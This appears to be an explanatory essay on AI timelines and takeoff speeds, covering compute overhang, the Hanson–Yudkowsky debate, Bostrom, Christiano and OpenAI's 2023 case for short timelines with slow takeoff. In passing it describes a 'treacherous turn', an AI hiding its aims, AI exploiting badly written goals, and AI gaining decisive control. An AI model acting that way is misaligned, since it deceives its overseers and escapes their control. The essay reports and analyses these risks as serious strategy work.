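# Which AI timelines and takeoff speeds are safer, and how developers argue and state their views

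## Timelines, takeoff and what "safer" means

AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Many people inside and outside these companies expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and a good number of them think the transition could end in catastrophe. They disagree about when powerful AI should arrive, and how quickly it should then improve, to make catastrophe less likely. Some would prefer it to arrive late, so that researchers and governments have more years to prepare. Others would prefer it to arrive early, because they think it would then improve more gradually. They disagree partly about facts, but also because they use terms differently and have different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe.

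### Two dates and the time between them

A timeline is the time from now until AGI or another stated milestone, and a "short" timeline means the milestone is near. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also reports that forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers depended heavily on how the milestone was worded. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

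Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful AI, and the shorter this period is, the faster the takeoff. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, traces the classic definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which measures takeoff speed by the time from AGI to superintelligence. The timeline is the time from today until AGI.

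Two forecasters can expect exactly the same events, including superintelligence in 2036, and still give different timelines and takeoff speeds because they define "AGI" differently. One who applies the term to a 2028 system has a short timeline and an eight-year takeoff, while one who reserves it for a 2035 system has a longer timeline and a one-year takeoff. Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind, and so exaggerate how long takeoff will last.

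Her remedy is to measure takeoff by what AI does to the world. If AI could do all the intellectual work of human scientists in 2028, she would ask how many years of progress in batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft each calendar year then brought, judged by the human rate of the last twenty years. On a classic "fast" view, AI research automates itself, vastly superhuman AI follows within months, and that AI takes months or even days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a "slow" view, AI's improvement of AI also depends on factories and chip plants, so it happens more gradually, although the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Others use different measures. The researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth. Tom Davidson, whose model Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reviews, used the time from AI that can do 20% of human jobs,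 weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, which he put at about three years. That is much longer than the days or hours that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes as a fast takeoff in its textbook, but it is still very little time to pass a treaty.

Timelines can be short or long, and takeoff can be slow or fast, which gives a matrix of four scenarios. OpenAI used this matrix in 2023 to argue that short timelines with slow takeoff are the safest of the four. The dates below are only examples.

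| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2038 | AGI in 2028, superintelligence the same year |
| **Long timelines** | AGI in 2050, superintelligence in 2060 | AGI in 2050, superintelligence the same year |

All four boxes are logically possible. A commenter on the post *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* observed that one person can consistently expect an explosive takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. The sources seem to disagree about which combinations are more likely. Cotra thinks that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later start, while the post's title links gradual takeoff to an earlier one. The two claims may well be compatible, since they hold different things fixed. If AI research is harder than people think, AGI comes later and each step after it takes longer too.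 But for a given level of difficulty, gradual progress brings AGI sooner because weaker AI systems already help with the research.

### Speed and smoothness

The length of a takeoff, measured in calendar time, is distinct from its smoothness. A takeoff is continuous if capability grows without large jumps between one system and the next. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model the debate about AI risk, defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden jump, much quicker than expected from the earlier trend, but does not require a mathematical break in the curve.

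A fast takeoff can be continuous. Suppose that AI improves only because developers train it with more computing power, that superintelligence needs four times as much as AGI did, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. Takeoff then lasts one year, even though each system along the way is only slightly better than the one before it. Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though each point on it is only a little higher or lower than its neighbours.

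A slow takeoff can also happen in jumps. For example, AGI might arrive and then hardly improve for six years because a key idea is missing. Once somebody finds the idea, the best system might go from the level of a competent office worker to that of the best scientists within a month. After another six years, a second idea might bring superintelligence just as quickly. This takeoff would last twelve years, but nearly all of the change would happen in two months. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, as a real candidate for a technology that advances in jumps, because 99% of the work would presumably yield far less than 99% of the ability.

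The post *takes on takeoff* lists some reasons why jumps in capability matter for safety even when there is plenty of time. A safety method that worked before the jump may stop working after it, and its earlier success may have made people complacent. Some methods use a trusted system to supervise a slightly more capable one, which doesn't help if the next system is far more capable. A warning shot, an alarming but survivable accident, may come too late or not at all. In the twelve-year example, researchers have six years to study AGI but may learn little about the system that appears in the seventh.

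Readers also confuse "slow takeoff" with "long timelines", because "slow" suggests that the whole process takes longer. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon admits to misreading the term for a long time and suggests the confusion arose because Christiano, who seems to have popularised it, happened to expect takeoff to be both smoother and later. Many writers say "slow" when they mean "smooth", but a smooth takeoff may reach superintelligence sooner, because moderately capable AI speeds up AI research along the way, whereas in a sudden takeoff it contributes little until near the end. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point in terms of graphs, where the "slow" curve is higher than the "fast" one at every point because it started to climb earlier. Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". These terms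 avoid the confusion about dates but describe only the shape of the curve, so anyone who cares how many months there will be to react still needs a word for its length.

### Compute overhang

Arguments that timelines affect takeoff often depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. A compute overhang is, roughly, computing power that already exists but is not yet used in the strongest systems, so capability could jump once it is. People don't agree on a more precise definition. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking some friends what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless, and the criticism has some merit. Arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so the definition is of little use unless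 it specifies the methods.

One of the two main senses concerns unused chips. Under the post's preferred definition, an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. If a company trains its best model on 100,000 chips and could have a million working within months, its next model might be much stronger than the trend would suggest. An older, related idea concerns running AI systems rather than training them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when somebody writes the software, so a great many others follow the first such system almost at once. Without an overhang, the first system would be expensive to run and would stay rare for a while.

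The other main sense of overhang concerns algorithms. The first AGI will probably use its compute wastefully. Suppose it takes 100 units of compute to train, and better algorithms, which the AGI itself may help to find, could produce an equal system with one unit. With its 100 units, the developer could then train a hundred such systems or, more worryingly, a single far more capable one. A commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* called this a "post-AGI" overhang and thought it straightforward that shorter timelines make it smaller. This is not obvious, because an AGI built early might run on less hardware, but its algorithms would also be cruder and so have more room for improvement.

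Keeping the two senses apart matters because evidence about one may have no bearing on the other. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reported in April 2026 that leading AI developers feared they had bought too little compute, which hardly suggests that they had many idle chips. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the global total at the end of 2025, so a government or a very rich company might still redirect a good deal of the rest. A shortage of chips is also no evidence against a large algorithmic overhang, which a developer may face even if it constantly runs every chip it can get.

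### What "safer" can mean

People in this debate use "safer" to mean safe from different things. Many mean safe from loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. A slow takeoff is appealing here because developers can discover that a safety method fails and fix it before AI becomes much stronger. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, add that a slower takeoff would draw more people into safety work and leave time for tasks that must be done in sequence.

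Others worry about misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen. A slow takeoff may make this worse, because competitors have time to catch up and more people end up with dangerous systems. But the same spread of AI also works against the concentration of power. Cotra says that if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to produce several powerful actors and to keep the balance of power closer to the existing one, though they do not claim that this is better overall.

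Social disruption is another risk, and it could happen without a rogue AI or anyone misusing AI. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers AI that does most human jobs at a competitive price, and points out that mass unemployment has often led to unrest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress might arrive in a decade, and institutions would have to deal with all of it at once. Finally, if powerful AI would cure diseases, delaying it is also harmful, because people die of those diseases every year.

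Two people can agree on every fact and still rank the four combinations of timelines and takeoff speed in opposite orders. Suppose both believe that more time, before or after AGI, lowers the risk of losing control, and that a fast takeoff leaves dangerous systems in fewer hands and brings cures sooner. A person who counts only loss of control would rank long timelines with slow takeoff first and short timelines with fast takeoff last. A person who counts only misuse and the deaths that earlier cures would have prevented would rank short timelines with fast takeoff first and long timelines with slow takeoff last. Hardly anyone counts so narrowly, but people do weigh these harms differently, and forecasts of AI progress can't settle how they should be weighed.

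Other differences in ranking come from disagreements about facts. Someone may care most about loss of control and still prefer long timelines with a fast takeoff, because they think a slow takeoff would prolong a race in which companies under commercial pressure release systems they do not understand. This person disagrees with the first person about how companies behave.

### Preferring a scenario and causing it

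Even if everyone agreed on the best box, that would not settle what anyone should do, because nobody chooses a takeoff speed directly. A developer can decide how many chips to buy, which models to release and whether to pause training. A government can regulate or subsidise. How quickly AI then improves depends largely on the technology, such as whether each gain in intelligence is harder to find than the last. Developers could also agree to slow down once takeoff has begun, but all the important ones would have to join, and no single company can promise that.

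Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint about forecasts in general. To learn that an event has a 20% chance tells a decision-maker little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. What one needs is the risk that follows from each action:

P(catastrophe given the action) = the sum, over the four boxes, of P(box given the action) × P(catastrophe given the box and the action)

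In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% with long timelines and a slow takeoff, 20% with short and slow, 40% with long and fast, and 50% with short and fast. Long timelines are then safer whatever the takeoff speed. Now suppose that hurrying makes timelines short and gives a 70% chance of a slow takeoff, while holding back makes them long but cuts that chance to 30%, perhaps because unused chips pile up in the meantime. The risk from hurrying is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%, and the risk from holding back is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. Hurrying is slightly safer, even though it rules out the safest combination, long timelines and a slow takeoff. The result reverses if holding back leaves more than about a 37% chance of a slow takeoff.

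The last term of the formula also depends on the action, because different actions can lead to the same box. AGI may be ten years away because researchers work steadily for ten years, or because they stop for nine and then rush. Steady work lets people study a series of increasingly strong systems, whereas after a pause and a rush they may encounter the strongest system with little experience of its predecessors.

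Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares a world that fully automates AI research in 2027 with one that does so in 2045, and expects the later world to have the slower takeoff. OpenAI, by contrast, claimed in 2023 that shorter timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. Even if Forethought is right that later timelines correlate with slower takeoff, it does not follow that a company can slow the takeoff by waiting. A world may reach automated research only in 2045 because AI research is hard, and that difficulty would also slow the takeoff. If the research is easy, a company that holds back delays AGI without making the later steps any harder.

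## From sudden to gradual takeoff, 2008–2022

People disagreed about takeoff long before any AI company took a public position on it. In 2008 the main dispute was whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. By 2022 many people who worried about AI expected weaker systems to change the economy first. Paul Christiano, who did much to persuade them, still thought the whole process would take only a few years.

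### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that an AI better than people at designing AI could build a still better one, which could do the same again. He thought that after weeks or even hours of this, a single project's system might be able to take over the world. Hanson expected growth to come from many firms that trade with and copy one another.

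Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools often help improve other tools, and sometimes a set of them improves together very quickly, though he counted at most three such episodes in history that substantially changed world economic growth. UberTool plans to cause another in private by using its tools to improve its tools, selling almost nothing until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

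Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw early what computers would make possible and had a skilled team working on it for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools don't seem to have made even his own team radically more productive. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

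Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the key factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse helps an engineer design the next tool but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI improves the designer. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs would build on their earlier successes any more than human teams do.

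Neither precedent is strong evidence. Engelbart's tools did very little of the research, so his failure is weak evidence about AI that does all of it. Chimpanzees couldn't study the human brain and copy it, while AI companies can hire each other's staff and read each other's papers. Hanson listed such leaks among the things that keep a winner's lead small, along with shared standards and firms' need for one another's products. But a lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, so the two men disagreed largely about whether intelligence comes from a few big ideas or many small ones.

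They disagreed less about speed than one might expect. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another change of similar size would make it double about every two weeks. Hanson could therefore expect very fast growth without expecting one project to capture it.

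### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom made the question of speed more precise by defining three categories, which Katja Grace lists in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on the relevant chapter for an online reading group. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers used these labels differently. Takeoff lasts three years in Tom Davidson's compute-based model. Astral Codex Ten had called that kind of takeoff slow, but Bostrom would call it moderate.

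His model of the takeoff is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first people supply most of the effort. Bostrom calls the point at which the AI begins to supply most of it the crossover. From then on, making the system smarter also increases optimisation power.

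Even if the AI does all the work on itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, an intelligence explosion isn't guaranteed. If the first doubling of intelligence takes a year, how long the next few take depends on how recalcitrance changes.

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | The first four doublings take |
|---|---|
| doubles | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years |
| stays the same | 1 year each |
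| halves | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would occur within two years. This is physically impossible, so recalcitrance must eventually rise. In the first row, the AI improves itself without any help but is still far from an explosion.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, to be low at around human level. A project might buy far more hardware, the AI might quickly read everything on the internet, or one last insight might make the rest of the system work. He also expected success to attract money and people before the AI was driving most of its own improvement. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

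*Superintelligence 6* gives reasons to doubt the argument, mainly because of what has to happen before the crossover. Suppose Google made web searches 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement comes hardly any sooner. The feedback has little effect until a project produces most of what it needs for its own research, and extra investment may not get it that far. A commenter on the notes asks why easy sources of improvement would still be unused, since an AI that can read would presumably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Later practice supports this objection, since developers now train language models on enormous amounts of internet text long before those models can do everything a person can.

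The ratio is also hard to test, because there is no agreed unit for intelligence or recalcitrance. *Book review* (2014), on the blog Bayesian Investor, criticizes Bostrom for giving a vague but implausibly high probability to a takeoff lasting days, and for making little use of evidence about how brains evolved or how software usually improves. The criticism seems fair, since the equation shows which quantities matter but doesn't provide their values.

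### Hardware that waits for software

One of Bostrom's main reasons to expect low recalcitrance was hardware overhang. If chips improve quickly, programmers spend little time exploring what each generation can do, so they are more likely to find the right program when hardware already far exceeds the minimum the program needs. The AI would then have plenty of spare computing power.

Bostrom thought this would mostly make things more dangerous. People would have less opportunity to adjust during the transition. Limiting an AI's access to computers would be a less effective way to contain it, since it might need only a few fast processors. Small projects would be more likely to build a superintelligence first, because they would no longer need expensive machines. He suspected that large projects were more likely to solve the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what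 its makers intend. Abundant hardware might also encourage brute-force methods that produce systems nobody understands well.

He tentatively concluded that faster hardware progress was undesirable, but doubted that anyone could do much about it. The same reasoning creates a difficulty for people who want to delay AI, because the overhang grows if they slow down software while chips keep improving. His argument favours delay most clearly when hardware slows down too.

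### When waiting is dangerous

Bostrom's main reason against hastening AI is that people would have less time to solve the control problem, and civilisation would have less time to mature. But he adds that a superintelligence people could control might remove other threats to humanity's survival, which makes waiting dangerous if those threats are large.

He compares the two by distinguishing state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a certain state, so it accumulates over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new state and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The transition to a world with superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

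Suppose building AI today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and all other threats together carry a risk of 0.1% a year. Waiting twenty years exposes people to about a 2% risk from the other threats. If researchers use those years to reduce the AI risk to 7%, the total risk falls from 10% to about 8.8%, so waiting is safer. If they only reduce it to 9%, the total rises to about 10.8%. Waiting and building now are equally risky if the AI risk falls to about 8.2%. Bostrom modelled this trade-off in much more detail in a 2026 paper.

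The answer depends on the size of the other threats, and *Superintelligence 27*, another set of the reading-group notes, reports an argument from Kenzi Amodei that Bostrom underestimated them. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading through space. If that obstacle is still ahead of us, it probably isn't a rogue superintelligence, because such a system would spread and be visible. Some other danger would then be more likely than we think, and we should hurry. The absence of visible aliens is fairly weak evidence for this conclusion, because the obstacle may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins. The argument that it probably lies ahead depends on a disputed view of how to reason from one's own existence.

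Bostrom argues for delay from an impersonal point of view, which counts future people too. Someone who cares only about people alive now has more reason to hurry, since most of them will die within a century unless technology saves them. But according to the notes, even this person should become more cautious if long lives seem likely anyway, because people then have much more to lose.

Bostrom describes one more argument for haste, which he found in Eric Drexler's writing on molecular nanotechnology. The argument is that society will not prepare for a dangerous technology until it sees a large effort to build it. An effort that starts early will take longer, because the supporting technologies are cruder, which gives worried people more years to prepare. If work begun in 2020 would succeed in 2050, and work begun in 2040 would succeed in 2055, then starting early gives thirty years of preparation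 instead of fifteen, though the technology arrives only five years sooner. Bostrom reports this without endorsing it. The argument depends on the claim that people won't prepare otherwise, and he warns that trying to outwit the public in this way makes it harder for anybody to be trusted.

### Christiano's measure and his argument

In the influential *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would be gradual, with AI transforming the world before anyone built the kind of system that Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about most. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The intervals can't overlap because otherwise any growing economy would pass the test. At about 3% growth a year, output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even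 a "slow" takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

The main argument for gradual takeoff has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would already transform the economy and military power almost as much as AGI itself. If both premises are true, very rapid growth begins before the strongest AI exists, and systems nearly as good are already widespread when someone builds it.

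The best-known objection to gradual takeoff compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only a few times larger, yet only humans build rockets, which suggests that a small change can produce an enormous jump in ability. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. If it had been, they would probably have become much better at it long before humans appeared. AI developers try to make every generation of systems as useful as they can, so they should leave fewer easy gains for the next one.

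Other critics thought progress sometimes depends on an idea that suddenly makes everything work. One suggested that a new algorithm can make a whole class of problems far easier to solve, and that the last missing part of self-improving AI might be solved this way. Christiano asked for examples in which such a discovery had a large economic effect. He knew of none, and said even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff.

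His second premise seems weaker to me than his first if "slightly worse" means slightly less capable. An AI that does 95% of a researcher's work still has to wait for a person to do the rest, so it may be worth far less than one that does everything. Capability could then rise smoothly while its effects on the economy and on AI research arrived rather suddenly.

Measuring takeoff by world output has its own problems. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* expresses doubt that AI would noticeably affect output long before it becomes superintelligent, and a reply to it offers a simple model. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, human output stays constant, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1% of human output to 100%, so total output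 almost exactly doubled, which puts this case right on Christiano's line between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would rise by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast even though AI output grew smoothly.

A takeoff may also fail the test because the economy doesn't adopt AI in time. A discussion of the essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* distinguishes slow takeoffs that affect the economy from those that don't, and evidence that AI has little effect on output counts only against the first kind. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that people could lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe before economic growth speeds up at all. An AI system or its owner could gain control of something decisive, such as weapons or computer networks, while economic statistics still look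 normal.

In 2021 Yudkowsky called it disingenuous for Christiano to say that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He objected that "sooner" here is relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible, which differs between the two views. He said that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, measured from 2021. Christiano's claim is sound if the date of superintelligence is held fixed, but it gives no reason to think that a slow takeoff would begin at an earlier calendar date.

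### Why gradual seemed safer

Christiano argued that a slow takeoff would help in three ways. Well before AI could kill everyone, it would become obvious that AI was going to transform the world. Researchers could also try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to respond. He added that all this would happen within a few years, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

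People disagree about how much trial and error would help. Bostrom thought it had a limited role in solving the control problem, which he expected to require foresight and theory. He contrasted the control problem with a hypothetical weapon that would give every future war a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity. More time before that weapon arrived would be valuable in itself, because countries might gradually learn to avoid war. Nobody can practise on an intelligence explosion, so he thought the number of years before it might matter less than how much good thinking people did in them. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Experience with such a system would be worse than useless, because it would make people confident that the system was safe.

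If Christiano is right that slightly weaker systems will come before the most powerful ones, though, researchers can practise on the weaker systems. Some failures, such as an AI exploiting a badly written goal, will appear in these systems, and researchers can learn from them. A gradual takeoff helps much less with an AI that hides its aims, unless an early system hides them badly and researchers catch it.

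### Why sudden might be safer

One argument for a faster takeoff is that, as Bostrom thought, it would make a singleton more likely, meaning a single body that makes decisions for the whole world and has no rival. If rival powers with superintelligence would otherwise fail to cooperate, and that failure would be catastrophic, it might be worth accepting a more dangerous transition to prevent it.

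One reply to Christiano's post argued that making an AI safe probably makes it somewhat less capable, and that this matters more after a slow takeoff. The first safe superintelligence may then have to compete with dangerous systems that are already running, so it can't give up much capability. After a fast takeoff, it only has to stop humans from building a dangerous one. Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly easier, since each allows some plans that wouldn't work in the other.

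A short takeoff also leaves less time for things to go wrong between people. If the chance of a major war were 3% in each year that rivals feared they were losing the race, it would be about 26% over ten such years. A short takeoff would also leave less time to steal a dangerous model or build a cheap copy. In Bostrom's terms, a world full of half-finished, competing AI projects has a state risk, and a slow takeoff exposes people to it for longer.

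But the yearly chance may not stay the same. A government that expects its rival to become unbeatable within months has a stronger reason to attack now than one that expects to catch up. Companies can also race for many years before takeoff begins, and the prospect of winning everything would make them race harder. A fast takeoff may not involve fewer projects at the start, either. If a hardware overhang causes it, small groups can start one too, as Bostrom feared, and the world's future then depends on whichever group happens to be first. A single winner is an advantage only if it can control its AI and has tolerable aims, and a fast takeoff gives others little chance to check either.

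### One winner after a slow takeoff

Slow takeoff doesn't reliably prevent a single winner, either. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 post, Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. If that takes a thirty-year lead at the ordinary pace of technological progress, it would take three years when progress is ten times faster and less than four months when it is a hundred times faster, even if no single system is much better than the one before it.

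The argument's weak point is its assumption that the lead lasts. If a rival repeats the leader's path two years later, it stays two years behind while each year becomes more important. But if the rival can buy or copy the tools that made the leader faster, it will catch up faster too, and the lead will shrink to months or weeks. Kokotajlo later judged a key step in his argument to be flawed. A narrower claim remains, that a leader who keeps its best AI secret and uses it mainly for its own research might pull away even in a gradual takeoff. This claim returns to Hanson's UberTool and his question about how much information leaks.

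### Jumps, length and leads

The arguments for slow takeoff depend on different features of it. The argument about regulation depends mainly on time. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law can't respond to a three-month takeoff, however smooth, but it could respond during a long gap between two jumps. The arguments about trial and error and about warnings depend on both smoothness and time, so a smooth takeoff lasting a week would offer hardly any of the benefits that Christiano described.

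The argument about war and proliferation depends only on takeoff being short. The argument about a single winner depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. A project six months ahead may become the single winner if takeoff lasts three months, whether or not progress is continuous. A discontinuous jump could have the same result in a takeoff that lasts twenty years, if nobody else can reproduce it quickly. So evidence that AI improves smoothly weakens the older scenario in which a small team surprises the world, but most of the danger of concentrated power remains.

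In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed affects what safety researchers should work on. He thought the most important question was whether AI would already be a very big deal just before AGI. If not, the few people then worried about AI catastrophe might have to solve most of the technical problem themselves, without the powerful systems they were trying to make safe. If so, companies and governments would later put far more people and money into the problem and would have better systems to study. In that case, it made more sense for current researchers to do what those people would not do in time, such as developing methods they could pick up quickly or identifying problems they were likely to neglect.

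## OpenAI's case for short timelines and slow takeoff, 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He defined AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans, and treated takeoff as starting with the first AGI. He wrote that "many of us" thought short timelines with slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

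This claim is in a footnote, though some copies of the post also print it in the main text. The footnote is attached to Altman's statement that society can't and shouldn't stop AGI development forever, because the benefits would be so great. The footnote first lists some "gifts", ways in which the problem had turned out easier than OpenAI expected. For example, AGI seemed to need so much compute that the world would know who was building it, and language models had proved surprisingly good at learning what people prefer. Altman did not say how soon "short" was or how long a slow takeoff would last.

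He was a little more specific in an interview that year (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He gave an example in which takeoff starts either next year or in twenty years, and then takes either one year or ten. He said he was very afraid of fast takeoffs and thought longer timelines made a slow takeoff harder to achieve. He called short timelines with slow takeoff "the most likely good world", and said OpenAI was organised to have the most impact in that world and to push for it.

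The most likely good future doesn't necessarily come from the safest scenario. Suppose short timelines with a slow takeoff have a 40% chance of happening and a 70% chance of going well if they do, while long timelines with a slow takeoff have a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of going well. The chance that the short-timeline scenario happens and goes well is then 28%, against 9% for the long-timeline one, even though long timelines are safer. A company with these beliefs might sensibly prepare for short timelines, but the beliefs give it no reason to make timelines shorter.

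### Releasing early and slowing down later

The main text of the post argues for gradual deployment. OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people used them. Altman argued that this would let people and institutions get used to AI, and governments regulate it, while the stakes were still fairly low. He thought planning without real-world experience was very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and that OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models. He accepted that deployment might one day do more harm than good, for instance by accelerating an unsafe race, and said OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

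Altman's plan was to move quickly in 2023 and slow down later, at a point the post does not identify. He expected that even a takeoff that began slowly would be quick in its final stages. He thought AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that society might need the extra time even if the technical safety problem did not require it. He also suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how quickly they increased the compute used to train new models.

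Gradual deployment doesn't require short timelines, though. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that a company that mainly wanted society to adapt would wait to release each new system until people had adjusted to the last one and researchers had learned what they could from it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody had even partly adapted to any of these. He granted only that OpenAI was not doing its research in secret and releasing everything at once.

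He guessed at another argument that might justify the hurry. Suppose the most safety-minded developers are two years ahead of everyone else, so they can slow down for a total of two years before the others catch up. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years with weak chatbots. Researchers should learn more if the developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, because they could then spend those two years studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones. On this argument, the leaders should keep going at full speed until then.

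This only works if the lead lasts, and Alexander gave several examples of leads that did not. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months, and small startups soon matched its image generator. A developer may also be reluctant to give up its lead. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Alexander asks who decides what the project's chances are and whether it is safety-conscious enough.

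### Hadshar and Davidson's version

The fullest version of the argument comes from outside the company. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson published *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* in 2023. Neither worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leaders, and neither fully accepted the conclusion. They wanted to state the argument so well that Altman would recognise it as his own, so that critics would have something definite to criticise. They make four claims:

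1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. Time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it can be worth losing some early time to make takeoff longer.
4. People can get through short timelines and a slow, continuous takeoff safely.

Altman usually spoke only of slow takeoff. Hadshar and Davidson added "continuous" because they thought it made the argument stronger and was probably what he meant.

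They also concede that long timelines would be safer if takeoff were equally slow and continuous either way, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. People who quote Altman's footnote often miss this concession. In their version of the argument, short timelines help only by making a slow takeoff more likely, so if hurrying doesn't have that effect, the argument gives no reason to hurry.

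A defender of OpenAI might concede less. A ten-year takeoff that starts in 2025 among five careful companies could be safer than an equally slow one that starts in 2045 among fifty careless ones. Hadshar and Davidson make a similar argument in response to the worry that a slow takeoff lets dangerous AI spread. They say that if timelines are short, the developers who have such AI are more likely to be today's leading companies, which may cooperate better than whoever would replace them. So it matters whether the leading companies are few and careful and will stay that way until takeoff.

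### A few cautious companies

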